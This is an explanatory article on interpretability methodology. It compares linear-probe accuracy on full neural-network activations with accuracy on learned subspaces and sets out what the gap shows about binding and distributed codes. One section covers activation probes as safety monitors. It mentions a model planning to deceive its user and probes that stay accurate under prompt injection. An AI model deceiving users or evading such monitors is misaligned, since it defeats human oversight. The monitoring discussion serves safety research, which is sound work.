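# Comparing probe accuracy on full activations and on a learned subspace: what the gap shows about how a model represents information

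## Probes, subspaces, binding and the basic comparison

A neural network computes many intermediate values between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from those values, such as whether a verb is singular or what job a person in the text has. If the probe predicts the label correctly on new inputs, the values contain information about it. Researchers can then run the probe on a small learned part of the same values and take the difference between the two accuracies as evidence about how the network stores the information. The comparison matters most for binding, the information about which attribute belongs to which entity, because it is unclear whether networks store binding compactly or spread it out.

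Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to follow what happens inside a network from layer to layer. They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

### Activations, probes and subspaces

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and one position for one input. In a language model, each position is a token, a word or word piece in the text. In the model that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, each vector has 5,120 numbers.

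A linear probe scores each class by a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. For an activation *h*, class *j* gets the score *w*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is a list of weights and *b*ⱼ is the constant, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights and constants, while the network stays frozen. The probe is limited to weighted sums because a more powerful classifier might compute the label from other information in the activation. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a linear probe tests whether a property is linearly accessible, and probes with extra nonlinear layers test whether a more flexible mapping can retrieve it.

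Activations with only three coordinates can be pictured as points in a room. Two coordinates give the position over the floor and the third gives the height. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. The floor is a subspace of rank 2 because it is made from two directions, and the vertical line through the corner of the room is a subspace of rank 1. The projection of a point onto the floor is the spot directly beneath it, so the point (2, 1, 5) projects to (2, 1, 0). Removing the projection leaves the complement, (0, 0, 5), and the two add up to the original point.

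Now suppose that the red points hang high, the blue points hang low, and the horizontal positions of both colours are random. A probe on all three coordinates separates the colours perfectly, and so does a probe on height alone. A probe on the floor shadows is 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. For the same data, the gap between full and subspace accuracy is therefore 50 percentage points when the subspace is the floor and zero when it is height.

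The useful direction can combine several axes. If the colour depends on whether the two floor coordinates add up to more than some threshold, a point's position along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0) determines its colour, while neither coordinate does alone. The diagonal is still a subspace of rank 1. The projection of (2, 1, 5) onto it is (1.5, 1.5, 0), and the complement is (0.5, −0.5, 5).

The same method works in 5,120 dimensions, although we can't picture it. If the columns of a matrix *U* are *k* orthogonal unit vectors, the projection of *h* onto the subspace they span is *UU*ᵀ*h*, and the complement is *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*. Some work measures from a typical activation μ instead of from zero. For example, *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) replaces *h* with μ + *UU*ᵀ(*h* − μ), which sets the part outside the subspace to its average value.

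### Binding

Binding is the information about which features or attributes belong to which object or entity, not just which ones are present. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt use the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Swapping the jobs gives "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." Both texts contain the same words, so a list of those words would not show who has which job.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make the distinction exact for images with two lists of zeros and ones. A feature code has one entry for each feature and marks whether it occurs in the scene. An object code has one entry for each possible combination of features and marks whether that combination occurs. Carried over to Greg and Laura, the codes come out like this:

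| | Greg is the nurse | Jobs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature code (Greg, Laura, nurse, physicist) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Object code (Greg–nurse, Greg–physicist, Laura–nurse, Laura–physicist) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in a representation *Z* as the mutual information *I*(*O*; *Z*), the number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about the object code *O*. Subtracting *I*(*F*; *Z*), the same quantity for the feature code *F*, leaves the binding information that the features cannot explain. The two versions of the Greg and Laura text have the same feature code, so if they are equally likely, the object code carries exactly one bit that the feature code does not, and a probe for "Greg is the nurse" that scores 50% has recovered none of it.

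The sentences differ in word order, so a probe could succeed by detecting that "nurse" comes before "physicist". Experimenters have to design the data to rule this out.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Run the network on many inputs whose label is known, such as texts in which Greg is or is not the nurse. Save the activation at a chosen layer and position, and set some inputs aside for testing.
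2. Train a probe on the whole activations of the training inputs. Its accuracy on the test inputs is the full accuracy.
3. Using the training inputs only, learn a subspace of a stated rank *k*.
4. Project every activation onto the subspace and train a new probe on the projections. Its accuracy on the same test inputs is the subspace accuracy.
5. Subtract. The accuracy gap is the full accuracy minus the subspace accuracy.

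The comparison has no standard name, and related methods differ in detail. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) takes the subspace from the weights of a trained probe and keeps that probe fixed instead of training a new one. *Logical subspace in LLMs* uses no probe. It projects the activations at every token, runs the remaining layers, and reports how much of the model's own task performance remains at each rank.

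People usually take a small gap to mean that the subspace is sufficient, which is the claim that it alone recovers the label as well as the full activation does, within a stated margin. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) define an information-theoretic counterpart called encapsulation, which requires that projecting onto the subspace lose less than a small amount ε of the information about the concept. They distinguish this from erasure, which requires that the complement contain almost none of that information. A small accuracy gap is evidence only about encapsulation, because a network may well hold a second copy of the same information outside the subspace. A small gap can also result from a coincidence in the data. Suppose the height of points in a room determines their colour, and the red ones all happen to hang near the door. Their shadows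 on the floor then predict colour even though they don't record height.

The riskier inference is the usual one, that a large gap means the information is spread out. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) provide a recent case in *A Bag of Concepts?*. They gave three language models sentences in which one person acts on another, such as a doctor and a nurse, and trained probes to identify each person's role. Across the sentences, each person appeared in each role both early and late, so word order alone could not give the answer. They tested the J-space, the part of the activation built from directions that each correspond to a word in the model's vocabulary, and kept up to 16 of these directions for each input.

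At the last token of the sentence, probes on the full activation scored between 0.975 and 0.989, where chance is 0.50. Probes on the J-space scored between 0.573 and 0.587, a gap of about 0.40 in every model. Probes on a random subspace of the same rank did no worse than those on the J-space, scoring 0.589 to 0.643. After the J-space component was removed, probes on the remainder scored 0.949 to 0.984, almost as high as on the full activation. So the role information lay mostly outside the J-space, though these scores don't show whether it occupied one direction there or hundreds. The J-space was not a learned subspace in the sense of step 3, because nobody had fitted it to the role label and its directions changed from input to input.

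Even on full activations, what the probe in that experiment learned about doctors and nurses was not a general code for who acts on whom. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on some pairs of people and tested it on a new pair, its full-activation accuracy at the last token fell to 0.283, well below chance.

Mathematics also limits what a large gap can mean. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that a linear probe with *K* classes uses at most *K* − 1 directions of the activation. The prediction depends only on differences between class scores, which depend on the activation only through differences between the weight vectors, so projecting the activation onto the span of those differences leaves every prediction unchanged. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label therefore uses a single direction, whatever the activation's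 dimension. If it scores 0.98 on full activations, a probe on some rank-1 subspace can also score 0.98, and a learned subspace that does much worse does not contain that direction.

### Three meanings of "distributed"

The word "distributed" is ambiguous here because people use it for three different things: information spread over neurons, over directions and over token positions.

The oldest usage of "distributed" concerns neurons, the individual coordinates of the activation. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. The accuracy gap does not show whether a representation is distributed in this sense. In the room, the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0) involves two coordinates,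 but rotating the axes by 45 degrees reduces that to one without moving the points. Similarly, a code can involve all 5,120 neurons and still have rank 1. Olah (2023), in an informal note also titled *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial sense of the word, since such a code is only a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed.

The comparison can address whether binding is spread over directions. "Distributed binding" has no settled definition, but a workable one is binding that a probe can recover from the full activation but not from any one subspace of a stated small rank. This is hard to establish, because an experiment tries only a handful of subspaces and the definition covers all of them. The limit on linear probes also means that a single yes-or-no label that a linear probe recovers well can never meet the definition. Candidates have to come from labels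 with many values, from information that only a nonlinear probe can recover, or from codes whose directions shift with the context.

Information can also be spread across token positions, in which case testing one position may mislead even if the subspace is well chosen. Huang and colleagues measured binding in DINOv2-Large, an image model with one summary token for the whole picture and many spatial tokens for its parts, using pictures of 18 coloured shapes each. Their best probe on the summary token recovered 48.5% of the binding information, while a probe that learned which spatial tokens to attend to recovered 92.2% from the full set. The probes were of different kinds, so the figures don't compare positions alone, but the summary-token probe was a deep network, so it was not a weak one.

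Language models show something similar. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about objects in seven boxes, with instructions that added, removed or moved objects, and a final sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activation at the last token. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9 accuracy, where chance is about 0.5. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 0.3 on the objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 0.12. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from earlier tokens once the question is clear, rather than keeping track of all the boxes as it reads. Someone who probed only the last token for the contents of every box would find low accuracy on both the full activation and any subspace, so the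 gap would be small and would not show where the facts were. To cover several positions, an experimenter has to join their activations into one long vector, which multiplies the number of coordinates the probe has to fit.

### What a compact code is good for

The comparison is partly of practical interest, because if a few directions hold the information, a monitor can track those directions while the model runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a diagnostic technique to active safety monitors. They need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model computes anyway, whereas the alternative is to pass the full output through another language model.

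Binding matters to such monitors because a list of concepts is often not enough. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model, with only the roles reversed. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built probes to recover whole propositions, such as that Greg works as a nurse. They found that the probes stayed accurate in several settings where the model's own answers did not, including prompt injections (instructions planted in the input to mislead the model). Their method relies on a "binding subspace" in which the activations for Greg and "nurse" are similar and those for Greg and "physicist" are not. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also proposes a subspace for monitoring relations between entities.

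The other use is editing. Guerner and colleagues controlled whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs by changing the activation along one direction, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) shifted the activations of two entities along one estimated difference vector. The model then answered questions about the entities as if they had swapped attributes, and its accuracy on one of them fell from 0.99 to 0.00. Shifting along random vectors had almost no effect.

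A subspace has to meet a stricter condition for editing than for monitoring. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. A good enough decoder might succeed, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. Such a decoder is enough for monitoring if it stays reliable on new inputs. An edit, however, changes the model's answer only if later layers use the part of the activation that it alters, and probe accuracy cannot establish that, whether it is measured on the full activations or on the subspace.

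## What a gap can and cannot show in principle

People often use the same accuracy figures to support five different claims, one of which is that a model uses a subspace. The table lists what each claim predicts and the closest of Guerner and colleagues' four criteria for a good concept subspace.

| Claim | Prediction | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The label is decodable | A probe on full activations beats chance on test items | None |
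| The subspace suffices | Subspace accuracy matches full accuracy within the stated margin | Encapsulation |
| The complement lacks the label | A probe on the complement scores at chance | Erasure |
| The subspace holds nothing else | Among items with the same label, probes for other properties score at chance on the projections | Containment |
| The model uses the subspace | Changing the activation inside the subspace changes the output, which no set of probe accuracies can establish | None |

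The accuracy gap is evidence only about whether the subspace contains enough information to predict the property. Testing whether the rest of the activation also contains that information requires a probe on the complement. Testing whether the subspace is specific to the property requires probes for other properties, and testing whether the model uses the subspace requires editing the activation.

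In practice, one of these claims often holds without the others. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models, testing many combinations of model, layer and concept, such as a carried digit. In 89% of combinations the concept was decodable, meaning that its class means differed by more than they would if the labels were randomly shuffled. They then tested whether the activations formed a recognisable shape such as a helix, whether the shape belonged to that concept or to a related one, and whether the model's answer depended on it. Of the 1,330 combinations they put through every test, 46 passed all of them.

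By Kumar and colleagues' test, 81% of the shapes came from a related concept instead of their own. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 fixes the final digit, so a probe for the final digit can succeed by detecting the product. The shapes that did belong to their concept affected the model's output about as often as the others (41% against 42%), so evidence that a shape belongs to its concept was no substitute for evidence that it affects the output, or vice versa.

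### The four geometric criteria

Guerner and colleagues' encapsulation and erasure criteria concern information about the concept itself, while their containment and stability criteria concern other information. Containment requires the subspace to carry almost no information about which of the words with the same concept value comes next. Stability requires the subspace's complement to keep almost all of that information.

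Containment and stability each rule out the trivial solution in which the "subspace" is the whole activation. This solution satisfies encapsulation and erasure perfectly, because the accuracy gap is zero and the complement is empty.

Erasure is hard to measure because the complement can reveal a concept through a correlation in the text. Suppose a text uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Anything that reveals the verb then also reveals its number. In a worked example, the complement carries 0.88 bits of information about number even though the subspace is exactly right. Guerner and colleagues therefore measure information after pairing the subspace part of one activation with the complement of another, which breaks the correlation. They also measure it using the model's own next-word probabilities instead of a probe.

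Guerner and colleagues tested single directions for concepts with two values, such as singular and plural. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the directions averaged 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability. On average, then, one direction kept only half the information about the concept. This is consistent with the earlier point that a linear probe for a yes-or-no label needs just one direction, because Guerner and colleagues measured what the model itself, rather than a linear probe, could get from the direction.

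### One code, several gaps

A small example shows how much the gap depends on the choice of subspace. Suppose an activation has sixteen coordinates and the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2.

A probe on one coordinate can only predict the label from that coordinate's sign. When the label is +1, the prediction is correct unless the noise falls below −1, half a standard deviation below zero. The accuracy is therefore Φ(1/2), or 69%, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *z*.

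Averaging all sixteen coordinates leaves the label at +1 or −1 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 2/√16 = 0.5. The probe now errs only when the noise pushes the average more than two standard deviations toward the wrong label, so its accuracy is Φ(2), or about 98%. No probe on the full activation can do better, because equal weights are optimal when the coordinates are equally informative and their noise is independent.

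The average is also a single direction, (1, 1, …, 1). For the same activations and the same label, the gap for a rank-1 subspace can therefore be 29 points or zero. It can even be 48 points, as it is along the direction (1, −1, 0, …, 0), where the label cancels out and a probe scores 50%.

The label is encoded along a single direction, but that direction is spread over sixteen neurons. If the subspace is built one neuron at a time, accuracy therefore rises slowly, from 76% with two neurons to 84% with four and 92% with eight, and it reaches 98% only with all sixteen. This slow rise could easily be mistaken for evidence that the label needs more than eight dimensions.

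### Why an ideal decoder gains nothing from a projection

In the example, the average direction matched the full activation but did not beat it. With an ideal decoder, no projection can beat the full activation. Projecting an activation and then applying a classifier is itself a way to classify full activations, so the best classifier on full activations is at least as good as any classifier on the projections. More generally, no computation on a signal can add to the information it carries about something else, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality.

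The same rule holds for linear probes because a linear probe can include the projection in its weights. If a probe on the projections has weights *w*, its score is *w* · (*UU*ᵀ*h*), which equals (*UU*ᵀ*w*) · *h*. Every linear probe on the subspace therefore gives the same scores as a linear probe on the full activation with weights *UU*ᵀ*w*.

The rule could fail for other kinds of processing because a real decoder is limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader with limited computing power can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message therefore increases the usable information without adding any Shannon information.

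Xu and colleagues make this exact by fixing a family *V* of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. They define *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) as the lowest average value of −log *p* that any member of *V* can reach, where *p* is the probability it gives to the true label *Y* after seeing *X*. The usable information is the drop from the value without *X*:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

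Projecting activations onto a subspace cannot increase the information available to linear probes, because every linear probe on the subspace has an equivalent on the full activation. However, the amount of usable information depends on the type of probe. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two representations can look different to a restricted decoder and equivalent to a more flexible one. A gap therefore depends on the type of probe as well as the subspace. For example, if only a nonlinear probe can recover a label, linear probes may score at chance on both the full activation and the subspace, so the gap is zero.

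The gap is also closely related to the measure in *Conditional probing*. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline joined to the representation of interest, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. If the baseline is the projection onto the subspace and the representation is the full activation, joining them gives a linear probe nothing new, because it could already compute the projection from the full activation. The difference is then the full score minus the subspace score. If the scores are in log probability instead of accuracy, the gap estimates the usable information that the full activation adds to the subspace.

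Subtracting one probe's score from another's is harder to interpret when neither probe's input contains the other's, as with a subspace and its complement. Hewitt and colleagues first subtracted the score of a probe on the plain word embeddings of ELMo, an older language model, from the scores of probes on two later layers. The layers led by 0.20 and 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information. When the probes on the later layers also received the embeddings, the leads became 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The difference between the layers fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so half of the apparent difference came from information that the embeddings already had.

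### Why fitted probes sometimes do better on a subspace

Experimenters compare probes fitted to limited data rather than ideal probes, and a probe with more weights has more ways to fit noise. With 5,120 coordinates and only 1,000 training texts, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of the training set perfectly, even a random one. Xu and colleagues bound the error in an estimate of usable information by a term that grows with the complexity of the probe family plus a term that shrinks with the number of samples.

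The sixteen-coordinate code shows the size of the effect. Add 5,104 coordinates that contain only noise of the same size, making 5,120 in all. Take a simple linear probe whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Each weight is slightly wrong, and the errors add up across coordinates. With *n* training items, the accuracy on new items is roughly

Φ(16 / (2√(16 + 4 × 5120/*n*))).

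A probe trained on the full activations for 1,000 items reaches 91% accuracy. The same kind of probe, trained on the same items but restricted to the sixteen useful coordinates, reaches 98%, so the gap is −7 points. With 100,000 items, the full probe also reaches 98% and the gap disappears.

The restricted probe is more accurate only because the experimenter already knew which coordinates mattered. If the experimenter instead estimates a direction from the same 1,000 items by the same method, projecting onto it reproduces the full probe, including its errors. A learned subspace improves accuracy when fitting it uses additional information, such as more data or a correct assumption about rank.

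Real data show the same pattern. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) describes regressions that use a language model's activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. Performance typically peaked at a rank far below the full dimension, and the low-rank regressions often performed better than a standard regularised regression on the full activations.

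A negative gap is a sign that the full probe has too little data or too little regularisation. The same problem can also hide a real loss of information in the subspace. If the subspace misses information worth seven points of accuracy and the full probe loses seven points to overfitting, the measured gap is zero.

Even with unlimited data, the guarantee for fitted probes applies to the loss that training minimises, usually log loss, rather than to accuracy. A probe with a lower log loss can occasionally make slightly more classification errors.

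### The limit of *K* − 1 directions

The sixteen-coordinate code illustrates a general limit, because a linear probe for *K* classes uses at most *K* − 1 directions.

Subtracting the last class's score from every score leaves the prediction unchanged. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, describe the same freedom in a language model's output layer, where adding the same vector to every readout vector leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

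After the subtraction, the last class always scores zero, and every other class *j* has the weight vector *v*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ − *w*ₖ, where *w*ₖ belongs to the last class. These *K* − 1 vectors span a subspace of at most *K* − 1 dimensions. The part of an activation orthogonal to this subspace adds nothing to any score, so removing it changes no prediction.

Lee and Kondor define the "probe-invisible subspace" as the directions that no probe in a given set responds to. For one yes-or-no probe on 5,120 coordinates, 5,119 directions are invisible. A probe for a digit from 0 to 9 responds to at most nine directions. It may respond to fewer, since ten classes that lie in order along a line need only one.

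A gap shows only that the learned subspace, fitted with a particular objective and rank, misses something that the full probe uses. If a linear probe can recover a yes-or-no label from the full activations, some other single direction would close the gap, however large it is. Different objectives return different directions, so the gap depends heavily on how the subspace was fitted.

A probe restricted to the sufficient direction makes the same predictions as the full probe on any data, including data unlike the training set, so it also makes the same errors. Dawlah and colleagues' role probe fell to 0.283 on a new pair of people, and a probe restricted to its one visible direction would have fallen to the same score. A zero gap shows that the direction captures what the probe learned, which may not be the concept the experimenter had in mind.

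For labels with many values, the limit still leaves open what rank the probe needs. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that a linear probe with many outputs was 85% accurate when its weight matrix was reduced to rank 80 and 99% accurate at rank 120. The measured gap therefore depends on the rank tested, since it is sizeable at rank 80 and almost disappears at rank 120.

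A search for the smallest sufficient rank gives only an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller subspace. *Logical subspace in LLMs* describes such a search for judgements of whether an argument is valid. At one middle layer of each model, two directions were enough in Qwen3-8B and one in Gemma-4-12B, while earlier layers needed more. Linear probes could decode validity almost perfectly only from about the same middle layers, so the *K* − 1 limit did not guarantee a compact subspace for validity in the earlier ones. The limit alone does not explain the low ranks in the middle layers, because the test kept the subspace and ran the rest of the model, which need not behave like a linear probe.

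### Why a zero gap at high rank is empty

A large gap can come from a poor choice of subspace. Even a random subspace can give a zero gap if its rank is high enough, because it then keeps all the information in the activations.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove this for activations that lie in some subspace of rank *m*. Each activation can then be written as *h* = *Bz*, where the columns of *B* are *m* orthogonal unit vectors and *z* is a list of *m* numbers. Draw *k* random directions, with *k* at least *m*, and collect them as the rows of a matrix *P*. Measuring the activation along these directions gives *Ph* = *PBz*, which is *k* equations for *m* unknowns. With random directions the equations almost surely have a unique solution, so

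*h* = *B*(*PB*)⁺*Ph*,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves the equations. Everything in this formula is linear. A linear probe on the random measurements can therefore imitate any linear probe on the full activation, and an ideal probe shows no gap for any label whatsoever.

Real activations may lie near a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that the number of random directions needed then depends on the dimension of the surface, which can be far lower than that of the activation, although recovering the label may take a nonlinear classifier. Their argument uses a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which describes how well random projections preserve distances.

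Below the critical rank, random subspaces lose information gradually as the rank falls. In the sixteen-coordinate code, a random subspace of rank *k* captures on average *k*/16 of the signal's squared length, about as much as *k* of the original coordinates do. A probe on a random subspace of rank 4 would have roughly 84% accuracy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues saw the same rise when they replaced an image model's activations with measurements along random directions and trained a new classifier on those measurements. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy approached that of the original activations as they added directions. Directions that other methods had learned for named concepts, such as "striped", did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

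A second experiment, on artificial images, shows that a retrained classifier can score well even when the subspace is bad. The concept directions were learned from pictures that looked very different from the test pictures. A classifier trained on the resulting concept scores was 100% accurate, but one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes directly to the scores was 21% accurate. The scores had kept enough information to identify the classes without measuring the concepts they were named after. The usual comparison also trains a new probe on the projections, so it can miss the same problem.

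Even a subspace of modest rank can be large enough to close the gap. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that probes on the 64 directions of greatest variance, which were chosen without using the label, separated the classes about as well as probes on the full activation. The result justifies working in 64 dimensions, but it doesn't show where the model represents the label, since a yes-or-no label needs only one direction. A zero gap gives some evidence about location only at ranks where random subspaces still show a clear gap.

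### Redundant copies and the complement

More than one subspace can be sufficient. Suppose the code has 64 coordinates instead of 16, with the same noise. A probe on all 64 is almost perfect, and a probe on any 32 is 99.8% accurate. If a subspace contains half of the coordinates, it and its complement are therefore both sufficient. The gap is close to zero for each, and neither is the only place where the network stores the label.

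Networks often have this kind of redundancy. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) compares linear probes on random subsets of a layer's neurons with probes on the whole layer. In an image model trained to withstand deliberately altered pictures, a random 10% of the neurons were more than 90% similar to the full layer on a standard measure. The amount of redundancy varied with the training method and the task.

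Text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole passages for search and classification, show a similar pattern. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) cites findings that randomly removing up to half the dimensions reduces performance by less than 10%, while accuracy drops quickly once about 90% are removed. The effect also depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that classification could still work with only the first several dimensions of some embeddings, whereas search performance fell more when dimensions were removed.

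Testing the complement exposes redundancy, but the direction that is enough to recover the label can differ from the direction whose removal erases it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label perfectly, so the direction (1, −1) is enough. Its complement, the direction (1, 1), contains the label plus twice the noise, so a probe on it still reaches 60% accuracy. Removing the direction (1, 0) instead leaves only noise, so a probe on the complement is at chance, even though (1, 0) on its own gives only 69% accuracy.

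Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that the best linear predictor does no better than a constant guess, on log loss and similar losses, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Removing the label from the complement therefore means removing the differences between class means. For *K* classes, these differences span at most *K* − 1 directions, because the class means, weighted by frequency, average to the overall mean. The same limit applies to sufficiency, but the directions can differ, as the two-coordinate example shows.

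The table collects the examples, with ideal linear probes throughout.

| Code | Subspace | Full accuracy | Subspace accuracy | Complement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen noisy copies | One coordinate | 98% | 69% | 97% |
| Sixteen noisy copies | The average direction | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Sixteen noisy copies | Eight coordinates | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| Sixty-four noisy copies | Thirty-two coordinates | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
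| Label plus noise, and the noise | (1, −1) | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Label plus noise, and the noise | (1, 0) | 100% | 69% | 50% |

The gap alone cannot show how much usable information the complement of a subspace holds. Probing one of the sixteen coordinates gives a gap of 29 points, and probing the direction (1, 0) gives a gap of 31. The complement holds almost all the information a probe could use in the first case and none in the second.

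Even when probe accuracy on the complement is at chance, that result applies only to the type of probe used. If two classes have the same mean but one is more widely scattered, a trained linear probe learns nothing useful, while a nonlinear probe can guess the scattered class for points far from the centre. *MANCE* (2026) finds this kind of signal after linear erasure and removes up to two further directions, the ones where the spread of the classes differs most. It then needs a separate iterative step for the nonlinear signal that remains.

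## Choosing and fitting the subspace

The main methods for choosing a subspace differ in what they optimise and in whether they use the label, and both differences affect how to interpret a gap in probe accuracy.

| Method | How it chooses directions | Uses the label? | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Greatest variance in the activations | No | Some of the label lies in directions of lower variance |
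| Unsupervised partition | Blocks of directions that are as independent as possible | No | No single block contains the whole label |
| Output gradients | Greatest effect on the model's output scores | Only if the label decides which outputs to study | Some of what the probe uses has little direct effect on those outputs |
| Class means | Differences between the average activations of the classes | Yes | The probe uses correlations in the noise, which the averages leave out |
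| Partial least squares | Greatest covariance with the label | Yes | There are too few components |
| Reduced-rank regression and rank-constrained probes | Best prediction at a fixed rank | Yes | The rank is too low, or training missed the best subspace |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | The most informative entries in a learned dictionary of directions | Only to select entries | A few entries do not cover the label, whatever its rank |

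Experimenters can also search for directions along which replacing the model's activations changes its output in the expected way. This is a causal test, because the search optimises an intervention instead of a prediction.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on. The high-variance directions can be useless for predicting a given label if the information about that label lies in directions with little variance.

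Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models they studied. They trace this to massive activations, unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. They also trained probes on activations averaged over the first 64 tokens, using four text-classification tasks (two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions). The table gives the average accuracy over the four tasks for some of the models. Random guessing would average about 35%.

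| Model | First component's share of variance | Full accuracy | First component alone | Without first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 80.0% | 38.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 86.4% | 38.4% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 86.4% | 39.8% | 86.6% |

The gap for the first component is more than 40 points in every model, even though a linear probe uses at most five directions for any of the tasks, which have between two and six classes. Those directions differ from the first component, which is the direction with the most variance. The first component does matter for other reasons. When Delisle and Tan set it to its average value in GPT-2, prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73.

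A high variance threshold may still keep only a handful of principal components, because a few can account for 98% of the variance when one direction dominates. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) used a 98% threshold to test whether probes could tell which of ten languages a word came from. Probes on the full activation were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models and several others, probes on the principal components fell to about 9%, which is chance, while probes on the remaining 2% of the variance reached at least 99%. In the OPT and XGLM model families, probes on the principal components were almost as accurate as those on the full activation, and probes on the remainder did poorly. The same threshold can therefore give a gap of about 90 points in one model and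 almost none in another, even though language is easy to decode from the full activation in both.

### Partitions and gradients

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) divide the whole activation space into subspaces without labels. They propose that a model may store a variable that takes one value at a time, such as the identity of the previous token, in its own block of directions. If so, projections onto that block should cluster because many inputs share a value, whereas projections onto a block that mixes parts of several variables should scatter.

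The method rotates the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, each of which defines a subspace. Training adjusts the rotation to minimise the distance between each activation's projection and its nearest neighbour within each block. Training starts with small blocks of equal size and merges two blocks when their mutual information exceeds a threshold, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose the subspaces' dimensions in advance.

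Huang and Hahn tested the blocks in GPT-2 by replacing one block at a time with its value from another text. They did this for five pieces of information whose role in the model was already known, and scored how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks (higher is better). Their blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for groups of sparse-autoencoder features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for random directions. They didn't measure probe accuracy. A zero gap for one small block would be good evidence that the block contains the information, because the method doesn't use the label to choose the block. A gap for every block would be harder to interpret, because a method that separates independent variables may well put an entity and its attribute in different blocks.

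Gradient methods use the gradient of an output score with respect to the activation, which is the direction in which a small change raises that score fastest. Averaging the gradient over many texts gives one direction for each word the model can produce, and the J-space that Dawlah and colleagues tested uses directions of this kind. A gap means that some of what the probe uses has little direct effect on the output on average. The model might still use that information, for example if its effect is positive in some texts and negative in others, so that the effects cancel in the average.

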